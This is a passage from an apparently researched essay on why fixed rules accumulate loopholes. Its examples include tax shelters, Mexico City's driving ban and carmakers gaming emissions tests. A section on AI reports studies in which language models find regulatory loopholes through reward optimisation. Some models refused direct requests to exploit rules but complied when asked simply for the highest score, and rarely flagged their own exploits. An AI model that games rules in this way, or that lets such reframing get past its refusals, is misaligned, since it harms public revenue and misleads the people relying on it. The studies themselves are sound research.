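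The problem this argument identifies would remain even in Hart's finite and fully known world, because the laws in it give an answer for every possible set of options. But the argument applies to legal systems that weigh competing interests, which a single rule need not do. A weight limit for lorries on a bridge, for example, depends only on weight. The theorem also doesn't show how often people can profit from such manoeuvres or how much harm the manoeuvres do.

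The orphan subsidiary and the helmet worn on the arm also give little support to Katz's claim that mismatches between wording and purpose explain few loopholes. The subsidiary worked because a definition of control didn't cover directors with extra votes, and the helmet is an even clearer mismatch. Katz concludes that lawyers needn't feel bad about using loopholes, since a legislature with cyclical majorities has no "true" wish to frustrate. He may be right about laws whose aims conflict, but California's legislators had no conflicting aims about where riders should wear their helmets.

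### Why loopholes come back

Jehiel and Newman ask why firms keep repeating mistakes that other firms have already made. In their model, employers know every way in which a worker might conceivably cheat, but not whether cheating is actually possible in their line of work. Preventing it costs money, either in higher wages or in writing and enforcing an extra clause. When cheating is possible, events can run as follows:

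1. Before offering a contract, a new employer watches a few workers at other firms. The employer can see whether they cheat, but not what their contracts say.
2. An employer who sees cheating writes a tight contract that prevents it.
3. Workers on tight contracts behave well, so the next newcomer who watches them sees only honest work.
4. The newcomer can't tell whether cheating is impossible or the contracts are preventing it, but grows more confident that it's impossible. If confident enough, the newcomer saves money by offering a contract with a loophole.
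5. The worker cheats, somebody else sees it, and that person writes a tight contract.

If each employer watches one worker, half of all contracts have a loophole in the long run. An employer who starts out 60% sure that cheating is impossible becomes 75% sure after seeing one honest worker. Watching more workers reduces the share of contracts with loopholes, but slowly. If each employer watches k workers, that share, x, settles where x = (1 − x)ᵏ, so it is 38% for two workers and about one in six for ten.

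Reading other firms' contracts doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a clause may not reveal its purpose. Jehiel and Newman give the example of a ban on gathering in the coffee room, which could be there to stop idle chat or because the ceiling contains asbestos.

There is another possible outcome, which they call bureaucratic. If employers start out pessimistic enough, they may all write tight contracts forever, even when cheating is impossible. Because none of them risks a looser contract, they never find out that the protection is unnecessary.

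A founder who writes one permanent rule goes through this process only once. If the rule is loose, people can exploit it for as long as it lasts, and only people writing other rules can use the lesson. If it's tight, the founder's successors must live with its restrictions even if they don't need the protection. A particularly bad time to write the rule is after a long period of good behaviour under tight rules, because that record is reassuring but gives little evidence of how people would behave without them. A founder would do better to study places where looser rules failed, and to look back over many years. In the model, employers who look only at the present can all swing together between tight and loose contracts, while those who also look at the past usually avoid these swings.

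A trial period may not reveal the gap either. In a variant of the model, workers take time to discover how to cheat, so a loose contract "appears to work for a while, but then begins to break down".

In this model, employers deliberately leave loopholes to save the cost of closing them. If they could forbid cheating at no cost, they would always do it. A founder could therefore avoid loopholes by paying for every precaution, including the unnecessary ones.

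### The J. Crew trap door

Large loan agreements show what happens when skilled drafters try to avoid that expense. In 2016 the clothing retailer J. Crew was short of money, and its advisers combed through its 87,000-word loan agreement. The loan had been 1.5 billion dollars in 2014, and J. Crew's trademarks were part of the collateral. *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* (Ayotte and Badawi, 2024) describes what the advisers found. The section restricting investments had 21 kinds of exception, or carve-outs. One let J. Crew invest a limited amount in a subsidiary that had not guaranteed the loan. Another, intended for tax-efficient investment abroad, let such a subsidiary reinvest whatever it received from such investments.

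J. Crew argued that the two carve-outs together let it move trademarks worth $250 million into a subsidiary beyond the lenders' reach. It then offered the trademarks as security to holders of its unsecured bonds, which in effect put those bondholders ahead of the lenders. Lawyers called the second carve-out the trap door. Neiman Marcus, PetSmart and Cirque du Soleil later carried out similar transactions, though Neiman Marcus relied on a different permission.

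Ayotte and Badawi built a simulation to explain how sophisticated lenders could come to sign such a contract. An agent moves around a board of 100 squares looking for investments. Good ones score 10 points and bad ones lose 40. A contract sets the agent's action in each of 128 situations, defined by what is on its own square and the four beside it. The contract can send the agent in a particular direction, move it at random or let it act freely, in which case it takes any investment it reaches. Since bad investments usually lie just east of good ones, a contract can be adapted to block them based on their position.

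The simulation starts with 200 random contracts and runs for 300 generations. Each new contract combines terms from two earlier ones. Higher-scoring contracts are more likely to be chosen for this, and terms occasionally change at random. Ayotte and Badawi chose this method, a genetic algorithm, because lawyers also borrow terms from past deals that worked.

The best early contracts were crude. The agent typically took one good investment and then walked in a small square until its 50 moves ran out. Later contracts let it explore and invest more. Ayotte and Badawi then introduced mistakes by changing one term at a time to let the agent act freely. One important term made the agent ignore any investment with nothing beside it. Such an investment was usually a bad one whose good neighbour the agent had already taken. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

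| | Generation 50 | Generation 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Good investments taken | 1.32 | 2.95 |
| Bad investments taken | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Score | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| Score if the blocking term fails | −9.2 | −22.6 |

As the contracts became more effective, they also became more vulnerable to mistakes. The same mistake loses 18.5 points in the early contracts and 44.5 in the later ones, mainly because the later agents travel further and encounter more bad investments. The later contracts also have more terms in which a mistake would lose many points.

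Limits on activity reduce the damage. When Ayotte and Badawi made the later agents travel less purposefully, the normal score fell from 21.9 to 19.7, but the loss from the mistake fell from 44.5 to 38.1. Caps on investment similarly kept the loss at J. Crew to 250 million dollars. Riskier corporate bonds typically have no such caps, so the same trap door is more dangerous there.

The simulation doesn't show how often drafters leave loopholes, because the researchers put the mistakes in themselves and the agent never searches for any. Ayotte and Badawi also acknowledge that their contracts evolve without foresight, whereas real lawyers anticipate some problems. But the results suggest that making a mature, permissive contract permanent is risky. Lenders can tighten their next loan after a case like J. Crew, but a fixed rule can't be revised after someone exploits it.

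### Rules that avoid gaps

Chess comes close to Hart's finite world because its rules settle whether any move in any position is legal. Finding an unexpected move counts as good play rather than gaming, partly because the rules for moving pieces have no purpose outside the game. Gaps appear when a tournament organiser wants something more, such as hard-fought games for spectators. Two players who would both prefer a rest can repeat their moves until the rules entitle them to a draw.

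Other rules avoid gaps because they test for exactly what people want. A country can drive on the left or the right, as long as everyone keeps to the same side. A driver who keeps to that side has done what the rule is for, so there is nothing to game. Hart thinks such rules work because very few circumstances would make anyone want a different answer. He says much the same about the rule against killing, which has only a few exceptions, and about the formalities for transferring land.

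These last two examples are less secure than the rule of the road, because a rule stays free of gaps only while its author is willing to ignore other concerns. The self-defence exception to the rule against killing gives an aggressor a reason to block his own escape. The register of land sales works well until the law adds a second concern, that buyers shouldn't profit from bad faith. Then three buyers can each have a better claim than one of the others.

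The remaining option is to forbid more. J. Crew's lenders could have refused to allow subsidiaries beyond their reach, as some loan agreements do. That would have closed the loophole, but also blocked joint ventures and other investments that both sides might have wanted. Similarly, a park that banned everything with wheels would keep out wheelchairs and pushchairs as well as quad bikes. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, by Samuel Buell, describes the same dilemma in ordinary law. Constantly rewriting narrow rules is expensive and may still not keep up with evasion, while broad standards inevitably cover too much.

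Even a broad rule can leave gaps. British law could have required parent companies to include in their accounts every company in which they held shares. This would have covered the orphan subsidiary, along with many small investments that the parent did not control. A parent might still have controlled a company by contract, without owning any shares, but that would probably have been harder to arrange. Broader rules therefore tend to raise what economists call the manipulation cost, the effort or expense of passing a test without serving its purpose.

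The first premise is therefore too strong if it means that every rule must have gaps. Gaps are very hard to avoid when a rule has to allow useful conduct but stop harmful conduct that its test can't distinguish from it. In other cases, gaps mostly come from keeping a rule narrow, and a founder can avoid many of them by banning harmless things as well. But nobody can make exceptions to a fixed rule, and few founders would permanently ban wheelchairs in order to keep out every quad bike. Most fixed rules that people would want to adopt will therefore have gaps.

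## Who finds the gaps, and what the search costs

A gap in a rule does no harm until somebody uses it. The argument's second premise is that people find some of the gaps, and only a very few people need to look for them. An accountant who works out a way around a tax can sell it to hundreds of clients who have never read the statute.

### The market for avoidance

Searching for gaps is expensive. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructs 36 known American tax strategies. Most came from a public list of transactions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regards as abusive, which omits the details so that nobody can use it as instructions. Each strategy took a specialist at least nine hours to work out. Many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, and at that rate even rebuilding a scheme that someone else has already invented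 costs at least $9,000.

Inventing one presumably costs much more, but the inventor pays only once. Suppose that a device costs $500,000 to invent and $2,000 to set up for each client, and that it saves each client $10,000 in tax. No single client would pay for the invention. An adviser who takes the whole saving in fees, however, covers the cost with 63 clients and makes $8,000 from each one after that. In general, a device is worth inventing if

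n(s − c) > F

where n is the number of clients, s is what each one saves, c is the cost of setting the device up for one client and F is the cost of inventing it. Advisers will therefore look hardest where many people have the same problem, or where a few people have a very expensive one.

A fixed rule makes a device a safer investment and removes one of the two main reasons for secrecy. Tax advisers guard their plans because legislators might close the gap and because rivals might copy the idea. If nobody can change the rule, they only have to worry about rivals.

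The accounting firm KPMG ran this kind of business on a large scale in the late 1990s. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2003 that the firm had more than 500 "active tax products", and that four of them had earned it about $124 million. One of the four, BLIPS, created paper losses that clients could set against real income. KPMG sold it to 186 people for about $53 million, or roughly $285,000 each. KPMG searched for gaps in the tax rules so that its clients didn't have to, and it used a call centre in Indiana to find buyers for some of its products.

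KPMG also broke the law. One of its partners calculated that failing to register a particular shelter with the IRS would risk a penalty of at most $31,000 on an average sale that brought in $360,000. In 2005 the firm admitted fraud and agreed to pay $456 million. Prosecutors said its shelters had generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax.

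Much of this was therefore evasion, and McBarnet's "fraud insurance" failed. But KPMG's products are good evidence of how the market works, and they might have done better under automatic enforcement. American judges rejected many shelters of this period because the transactions had no real purpose apart from saving tax, and a procedure that checks only the wording would not test for purpose.

The market has continued despite these cases. *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown* (Natarajan, September 2026) reported signs that the authorities were preparing to act against a strategy that the hedge fund AQR had popularised among wealthy people.

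### A gap that needed no adviser

Some gaps are so obvious that people find them without searching. In November 1989, Mexico City tried to reduce traffic and clean the air by banning most cars from the roads for one weekday each week, according to the last digit of the number plate. Because the banned day depended on the plate, a household could still drive every day if it had two cars that were banned on different days.

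In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (2008), the economist Lucas Davis compared hourly pollution readings from before and after the ban began, and found no evidence that levels of any pollutant he examined had fallen. Nearly all drivers complied, but Davis found that the number of cars in circulation had risen. The mix had also shifted towards more polluting vehicles, since an old car is a cheap way to get a second plate.

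In this case, finding the gap took almost no effort, but exploiting it meant paying for a used car. That expense would hardly have been worthwhile for a ban lasting one winter, but the city had made the ban permanent.

A minority of households could have cancelled the ban's whole effect. If 100 households each own one car and drive it every weekday, and their plates are spread evenly, the ban takes 20 cars off the road each day and leaves 80. If 25 of those households then buy a second car and use both whenever they can, there are 125 cars, and four-fifths of them, or 100, may drive on any given day. That is as many as before the ban, even though three-quarters of the households leave their only car at home one day a week, as the city wanted.

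In the toy model of decline, people who game a rule cancel only their own contribution to its purpose, so the rule's effect never falls below 1 − g. In the driving example, the effect is zero even though g is only 0.25. When people who game a rule also create new harm, the rule can stop working even while most people obey it in good faith.

Davis's results don't show how much of the ban's failure came from second cars. Some households would have bought one anyway, and others may have taken taxis or moved their trips to the weekend. But households that bought a second car to get round the ban didn't need legal advice to do it.

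### Machines that search

Language models can now do some of the work of finding loopholes that clients used to buy from advisers. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* measures this with 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations that authorities amended to close loopholes people had found. The researchers removed those amendments to see whether a model would find the same loopholes again. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move the planted loopholes into fictional worlds.

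The researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers, receives scores and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Each round went as follows:

1. The model read the rules, the scoring system and any patches so far, and wrote several plans for getting a high score. Nobody told it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model translated each plan into actions, simulated the consequences and scored them.
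3. Plans that broke a patch earned nothing. The others earned more the higher they ranked, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. The system turned each successful exploit into a new patch and added it to the rules for the next round.

The trained model found 61% of the historical loopholes, and 91% of the strategies it found matched a historical loophole. It found the gaps in the drug patent rules in roughly the order in which American authorities had closed them, then found others that Congress has considered closing but has not.

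The rules changed after every round, so this result doesn't describe a fixed rule. The study's closest test of one is a comparison in which the same model, with no extra training, wrote all its plans in one go and nobody patched the rules.

| Method | Historical loopholes found | Planted loopholes found in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Many plans at once, no training or patches | 54% | 61% |
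| Repeated prompting with patches, no training | 43% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and varies earlier plans | 53% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61% | 52% |

Training helped on the real regulations, but the untrained model already found more than half of the loopholes, and it did better than the trained one in the fictional worlds the researchers invented. The untrained model could have read about some of the historical loopholes, which were all public. That can't explain its score in the fictional worlds, but the loopholes planted there follow well-known patterns, which may have made them easier to spot.

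The researchers also varied the penalties in the scoring system, from zero to 20 times their original size. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit but made little difference to the share of loopholes found. This suggests that a founder may not be able to protect a fixed rule with severe punishments.

In five of the real systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding new loopholes, reaching 65 in airline ticketing and 12 in the salary cap of the NBA, the American basketball league. But its best score in airline ticketing came in the first round. Under a fixed rule, that first exploit would have kept working, making the other 64 unnecessary.

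Patching seems to have made gaming much less rewarding, even if it didn't end it. Scores mostly fell after an early peak, and in four of the five systems no plan passed in the final round. The paper still describes patching as a race that never settles, because many later plans reworded an old exploit to suit the latest patch. Fixed rules lack this protection because they are never patched.

The researchers present their results as evidence of a mechanism and don't claim to measure economic damage. The simulator simplifies real institutions, and a language model decided whether each plan matched a known loophole, though it agreed with human judges in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The researchers also tested only open models, whose weights anyone can download, and gave them no tools. Four other models, some very small, found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, so the ability to find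 them doesn't depend on one unusual model.

### Inventing tax strategies

Real tax law is harder than a simulation, and language models were much less reliable at it in tests by Blair-Stanek and colleagues. For each of their 36 strategies, the researchers gave two models the relevant legal texts, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a plan. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working plan in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7.

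One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. It combined familiar legal components in a way that the researchers could not find in any court decision or IRS document. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) concedes that a court would probably reject the plan, a check that automatic enforcement would lack, but still calls it a "wake-up call".

Somewhat newer models had trouble recognising bad plans. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked the models whether it was still at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 classified 12 of the altered strategies as arguable, and Claude 4 classified 20 that way. This is a serious weakness for an ordinary taxpayer, because somebody still has to pay an expert to separate the good plans from the bad.

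Automatic enforcement could remove much of that expense. If the procedure is public, a searcher can run each plan through it and keep the ones that pass, as AI agents already do when they attack blockchain contracts. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) similarly translated a selection of corporate and tax laws into code and used a planning program to explore thousands of ways to arrange a multinational company.

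The comparison covered only arrangements in which the company did the same business in the same countries, so its profit after tax should have been nearly the same in each. But the company kept far more in some arrangements than in others. The most profitable group relied heavily on two Dutch provisions behind a well-known scheme that multinationals had used for about 20 years. The program needed only a way to calculate the tax bill to find these provisions, without any insight into tax law.

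In the MIT thesis *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) studied what happens when the enforcer also learns. One AI agent, the planner, designed transactions to reduce tax without looking suspicious, while another, the auditor, wrote patterns for detecting avoidance. The planner repeatedly found a known scheme and then discovered more effective versions of it. As the auditor adapted, the planner changed its approach, and the results swung between avoidance and enforcement. If the auditor had been unable to adapt, the planner would presumably have stayed ahead.

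### Stronger and cheaper models

The models in these studies are several generations old, so they poorly represent what a taxpayer could use today. In *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers planted serious flaws in existing legislation and asked six models to find them. The best model found 10% of the flaws, with a wide margin of error.

More recent tests have measured related skills. *EADC* (2026) found that three models, GPT 5.5, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, beat a baseline set by human legal experts at detecting deep-level compliance risks. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) has 193 research questions of the kind corporate tax departments handle. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, scoring 78% at about $13 a question. That amount would buy less than a minute of a lawyer's time at $1,000 an hour. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 72% at 32 cents a question.

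Neither test asks a model to invent a scheme, and even Fable 5.1 gave a fully correct answer to only 49% of the tax questions. But research takes up much of an adviser's time, so models have probably cut the cost of searching for gaps by a lot. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, the legal scholar Scott Shapiro (2026) says he thinks machines can now find loopholes before lawyers do.

### Why most people don't look

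The obvious objection to the second premise is that most people never search a rule for gaps and wouldn't use one if shown it. Habit and inattention explain part of this. The IRS estimates that about one in five eligible workers fails to claim the earned income tax credit, which Congress created for low-paid workers. If so many people miss money the government wants them to have, many will also miss money they could get through a gap in the rules.

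Many people also obey because they think they should. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities predicted their behaviour better than their expectation of being caught. But Tyler asked about breaking the law, and people who would never break a rule may be willing to game it.

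Evidence on whether people see tax avoidance as shameful is mixed. In a British government survey in 2015, about six in ten people said that using a tax avoidance scheme was never acceptable. But Kirchler, Maciejovsky and Schneider (2003) found that Austrian students, officials, lawyers and business owners viewed avoidance much more favourably than evasion.

How much shame people feel also depends on how obvious it is to them that they are gaming a rule. A person who buys an artificial loss from KPMG can hardly miss this, whereas a family in Mexico City that buys a second car may see the purchase as ordinary good sense.

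These attitudes slow the decline of a fixed rule. In the toy model, people who would never game it belong outside g, and they preserve some of the rule's effect. But these attitudes don't refute the second premise, because an adviser needs only enough willing clients to pay for the search, and KPMG had enough with 186.

### Whether cheap advice removes the brake

AI could weaken habit by making the search effortless, and it may also weaken shame. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were when they gave the job to a machine and chose how far it should favour profit over accuracy. This was lying, which is closer to evasion than to gaming, but delegating the report let people profit without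 asking anyone to lie.

People can ask for a loophole in the same indirect way. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, models often refused when researchers asked them outright for ways to exploit a rule. They almost never refused when asked for the highest score, though their plans exploited the same rules. When the trained model reviewed the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. A taxpayer who asks an AI system for the lowest possible bill may therefore get an avoidance scheme without asking for one or recognising it.

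There are still reasons to pay a professional. In *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, an opinion article for accountants, Farris (2026) complains that they now have to talk clients out of false tax advice from AI. In *AI Won’t Shrink Corporate Tax Teams Much. Here’s Why*, Sala (2026) argues that companies will still need tax staff because AI can't bear the legal, ethical or financial consequences of being wrong. Both reasons are weaker under automatic enforcement. If people can test a plan against the procedure before they use it, they can catch bad advice more easily, and when a plan passes, there is no error for anyone to answer for.

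Cheap AI also helps people who simply cheat. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Skatteetaten advarer om ny skattesvindel med kunstig intelligens* reports that the Norwegian tax authority has found people using AI to fake documents for fictitious deductions. But the authority has also reported five facilitators to the police, so intermediaries have not disappeared.

### Who gains

As long as finding and setting up a device is expensive, the gains go to people with large sums at stake. In the earlier example, somebody who could save only $1,000 would not pay $2,000 to set up the device. That person keeps paying the full tax while a richer neighbour escapes it. If AI brings the set-up cost down to $20, both can use the device. The rule then treats them more equally but raises less money, because g has grown. The claim that fixed rules eventually stop working altogether depends on g growing in this way.

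Rich people may not keep much of an advantage in the quality of their advice. On Vals AI's test, Fable 5.1 cost 41 times as much as Muse Spark and scored six percentage points higher. Rich people's more lasting advantage is that they have more income and assets to rearrange. Each of the 36 strategies that Blair-Stanek and colleagues reconstructed works only for a taxpayer in particular circumstances, such as dealing with a foreigner who owns an asset that has fallen in value. An employee with one salary and a rented flat could consult the best model available and still find no strategy to use.

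For taxes on complicated wealth, then, cheap search could bring many more of the moderately rich into g and still leave most people outside it. If the government needs to raise a fixed sum, the people outside g will have to make up what those in it no longer pay.

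## Whether gaming grows while a rule stays the same

The argument's third premise is that ways around a rule accumulate as people reuse and copy them. To test this properly, researchers would need a rule that nobody amended or enforced differently, and regular measurements of how well it achieved its purpose. The reward for gaming would also have to stay the same. If it rose, people might game the rule more even if they had learned no new ways around it.

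No well-measured rule meets all of these conditions, but a European car test, an American tax credit, the rules for taxing multinationals and an American accounting standard come close enough to be useful.

### A car test that hardly changed

From the 1990s until 2017, carmakers in the European Union tested new models on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A professional driver drove the car through a set series of speeds on a treadmill while instruments measured the exhaust. A separate test on an outdoor track measured how quickly the car slowed when coasting. According to the UK's Committee on Climate Change, regulators last amended the procedure in the 1990s and never officially re-checked its results on the road.

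At first, the test results were mainly a guide for buyers to how much fuel a car would use, and no policy on fuel use or carbon dioxide (CO2) depended on them. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars. The limit became law in 2009, and the EU phased in enforcement between 2012 and 2015. Reynaert and Sallee (2019) calculate in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* that carmakers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had not changed their fleets. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to official emissions between 2008 and 2010. Within a few years, these policies made a lot of money depend on the test, which had hardly changed.

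Researchers track the gap, which is the percentage by which a car's emissions on the road exceed its official figure. Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues (2015), in *From laboratory to road*, pooled data on almost 600,000 cars in six countries and found that the gap rose from 8% in 2001 to 40% in 2014. Their report is part of a series by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Later editions reported a gap of 42% (ICCT, 2017), then 39% for cars from 2017 (ICCT, 2019).

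The ICCT's newest figures, from *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), put the gap lower, at 4% in 2001 and 37% in 2016. The figures for those years come only from fuel logs that German drivers upload to the website Spritmonitor, and most of those drivers have private cars. Company cars typically have a gap about eight points larger. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain by several points, but every edition shows a large rise.

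### How carmakers passed the test

The test procedure left carmakers many ways to improve their results. Before the coasting test, they could tape over the seams in the bodywork, remove the mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. In the laboratory, they could choose a favourable battery charge, use special driving techniques and fit parts that customers would never get. These methods exploited what the procedure allowed, whereas Volkswagen's use of software to cheat American tests for nitrogen oxides was evasion.

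Tietge and colleagues estimate that flexibility in measuring a car's resistance on the track explained about a quarter of the gap in 2014, and that flexibility in the laboratory explained more than half. About a tenth came from technologies such as stop-start systems, which affect emissions differently in the test and in everyday driving. Another tenth came from equipment such as air conditioning, which drivers use but the test mostly ignored.

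An earlier report in the series found that a car model's gap jumped when the carmaker introduced a redesigned version. The average gap probably looks smooth because carmakers redesign different models in different years.

### Whether drivers were responsible

The gap could also have grown because people started driving faster, sat in more traffic or bought different cars. Reynaert and Sallee checked these explanations with fuel-card records from 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of them in company cars. The records included 24 million usable fill-ups from 2004 to 2015. The gap stayed between 12% and 20% for models released between 1998 and 2006, then reached almost 55% for those released in 2014.

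Reynaert and Sallee could separate a car's release year from the year it was driven. If worse traffic in 2010 had caused the gap, it would have affected both 2008 and 2009 models. After controlling for date, model, fuel type and annual distance driven, they found that the gap was still 41 percentage points larger for 2014 models than for the oldest ones. Also controlling for the cars' ages reduced the difference to 34 points.

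They also considered whether people drive less carefully when a car uses less fuel. If so, the gap should have been larger and grown faster for diesel cars, which are about 30% more efficient than petrol cars, but it wasn't larger and didn't grow faster. The gap increased at each of the ten brands with the most data.

This is good evidence of gaming, but not proof, because the limit applied to every carmaker at once and there was no exempt group to compare them with. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive, but say they can't think of a plausible alternative explanation.

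Carmakers funded the facilities that tested their cars, and testers may have become more lenient as more money came to depend on the results. An automatic procedure would not become more lenient, so gaming probably grew faster under the NEDC than it would under automatic enforcement.

### What the emissions limit still achieved

Carmakers made some real improvements. In the Dutch data, fuel use on the road fell from 6.5 litres per 100 kilometres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. The official figure fell much further, from 6.2 litres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

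German data covering a longer period show nearly the same result. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) compares combustion and hybrid cars built in 2009 and 2022, converting the later official figures to the old test's scale. Official emissions fell by 28 grams per kilometre but real emissions fell by only 10, so about 64% of the official reduction did not occur in real driving.

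The EU also tightened the limit, from 130 grams per kilometre for 2015 to 95 for 2020–21, which pushed real emissions down while gaming pushed them up. If the limit had stayed at 130 grams, a carmaker that just met it with a gap of 10% would have sold cars that really emitted 143 grams. If it then learned to widen the gap to 40%, it could have sold cars that emitted 182 grams and still passed. Growing gaming under a fixed limit can therefore undo improvements that carmakers have already made.

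Carmakers gained from gaming because it was cheaper than building more efficient cars, and buyers may have gained too. Reynaert and Sallee simulated a policy that required a 5% cut in emissions, which carmakers met entirely by gaming. Compared with honest compliance, buyers who believed the false figures lost about €17 per household by choosing the wrong car, but gained about €232 from lower prices. Average emissions per car were about 6% higher, and people bought more cars. Without the policy, gaming only misled buyers, which cost them about €24.

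How much buyers gain depends on how much honest compliance would have cost. In a version where carmakers could have cut emissions with cheap technology that saved buyers more in fuel than it cost, gaming left buyers about €375 worse off.

Governments also lost money because they had tied taxes to the false figures. Tietge and colleagues estimated that the Dutch government lost up to €3.4 billion a year.

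### A stricter test, and a slower rise

In 2017 the EU began replacing the NEDC with the more demanding Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). In the German fuel logs, the gap for cars registered in 2018 was 30% under the old test but only 8% under the new one. The gap was smaller because the official figures had become more realistic, not because the cars had become cleaner.

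Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use. The European Environment Agency publishes the data, which now cover 9.9 million cars and vans. The meters, the German logs and the Dutch fuel cards disagree about what has happened to the gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids:

| Source | Drivers | Gap under the WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| German fuel logs | Mostly private | 8% in 2018, 11–12% in 2021–2023, steady in 2024 |
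| On-board meters | Private and company | 18% in 2021, 19% in 2023 |
| Dutch fuel cards | Business | Falling from 2018 to 2022, then rising |

Díaz and colleagues think the difference in level between the logs and the meters comes largely from company cars, which typically make up about 60% of new registrations in Europe but are rare in the logs. The meter data are also less reliable for 2023 than for earlier years, because they cover only 13% of that year's cars and may include too many expensive ones. The gap is 19% when the sample is weighted to match actual registrations and about 23% without the weighting.

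The Dutch series comes from Steinmetz, Onverwagt and Bhoraskar (2025), in *Real-world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars*. They estimate that a lower daytime speed limit on Dutch motorways cut emissions from petrol and diesel cars by about 3%. That could explain part of the early fall in the gap, since slower driving reduces real emissions without changing the test results.

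All three sources show some increase after 2021 or 2022, but a far slower one than under the old test. In 2015, Tietge and colleagues predicted a WLTP gap of 23% in 2020 and 31% in 2025. Gaming the new test may therefore be harder, or carmakers may have needed to do less of it because they could meet the limit by selling electric cars.

The gap also varies a lot between brands under the same test. Between 2021 and 2023 it averaged about 9% at Toyota and 26% at Renault and Fiat, and it didn't grow at Toyota, Suzuki or Ford. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study of 7.7 million cars, found that weight and engine power explain much of the variation in real emissions between combustion cars, so a brand's gap isn't a direct measure of how much it games the test.

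Real emissions have fallen little except where people have bought electric cars. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average for new cars that weren't fully electric fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 1%. That estimate probably understates the fall, because it uses the logs for earlier years and the meters, which give higher readings, from 2021. Correcting for this would make the fall about 6%, still much smaller than the official one.

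### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap, for a different reason. These cars can run on a battery or burn fuel, so the official figure depends on the share of their driving that is electric. The WLTP estimates this share with a formula, called the utility factor, instead of measuring it. The formula assumes that people will drive electrically more often if the battery takes them further.

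Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre when burning fuel, and the formula assumes that 80% of its driving is electric. Ignoring other details, its official figure is 30 grams. If drivers use the battery for only 30% of their driving, the car actually emits 105 grams, which is 250% above the official figure. The carmaker then fits a larger battery, and the formula raises the assumed share to 85%, so the official figure falls to 22.5 grams. If drivers don't change their habits, the car still emits 105 grams, but the gap rises to 367%.

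In the meter data, the average gap for plug-in hybrids rose from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023. The gap grew further for cars registered in 2024, which averaged 145 grams on the road and 24 in official tests, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (Popa, 2026) gives an average of 169 grams for petrol and diesel cars, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only about 14% less.

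It isn't clear how much of this is gaming. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles* summarises a study of around one million cars, which found that the main cause was how little they were driven on electricity. Carmakers don't control how often drivers plug in, and drivers who don't plug in aren't trying to pass a test. But the formula makes a heavy car with a big battery look almost clean, and carmakers choose whether to build such cars.

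The EU has begun to correct the formula, and a further correction is due to take effect by 2027. Steinmetz and colleagues estimate that the new formula will reduce the gap from about 300% to about 200%. But T&E's *Still smoking* found that when carmakers upgraded models after the first correction in 2025, longer electric range offset three-quarters of the rise in official emissions that the correction caused. The longer range is what the EU wanted if drivers use it, but closer to gaming if they don't. Carmakers are lobbying to cancel the next correction.

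Including plug-in hybrids raises the average gap between official and real emissions in the 2021–2023 meter data from 18% to 47%. Plug-in hybrids therefore account for most of the gap on this measure, which shows how a new product can suddenly weaken a rule that had been losing effect only slowly.

### Learning from the neighbours

The clearest evidence that people copy each other comes from the earned income tax credit for low-paid American workers. The credit rises with earnings up to a maximum, stays flat over a range of earnings, and then falls. For a self-employed parent of two, each extra dollar of income reported while the credit is rising adds 40 cents to the credit and about 15 cents in tax. Once the credit reaches its maximum, a further dollar only adds tax. The most profitable income to report is therefore the lowest one that earns the maximum credit.

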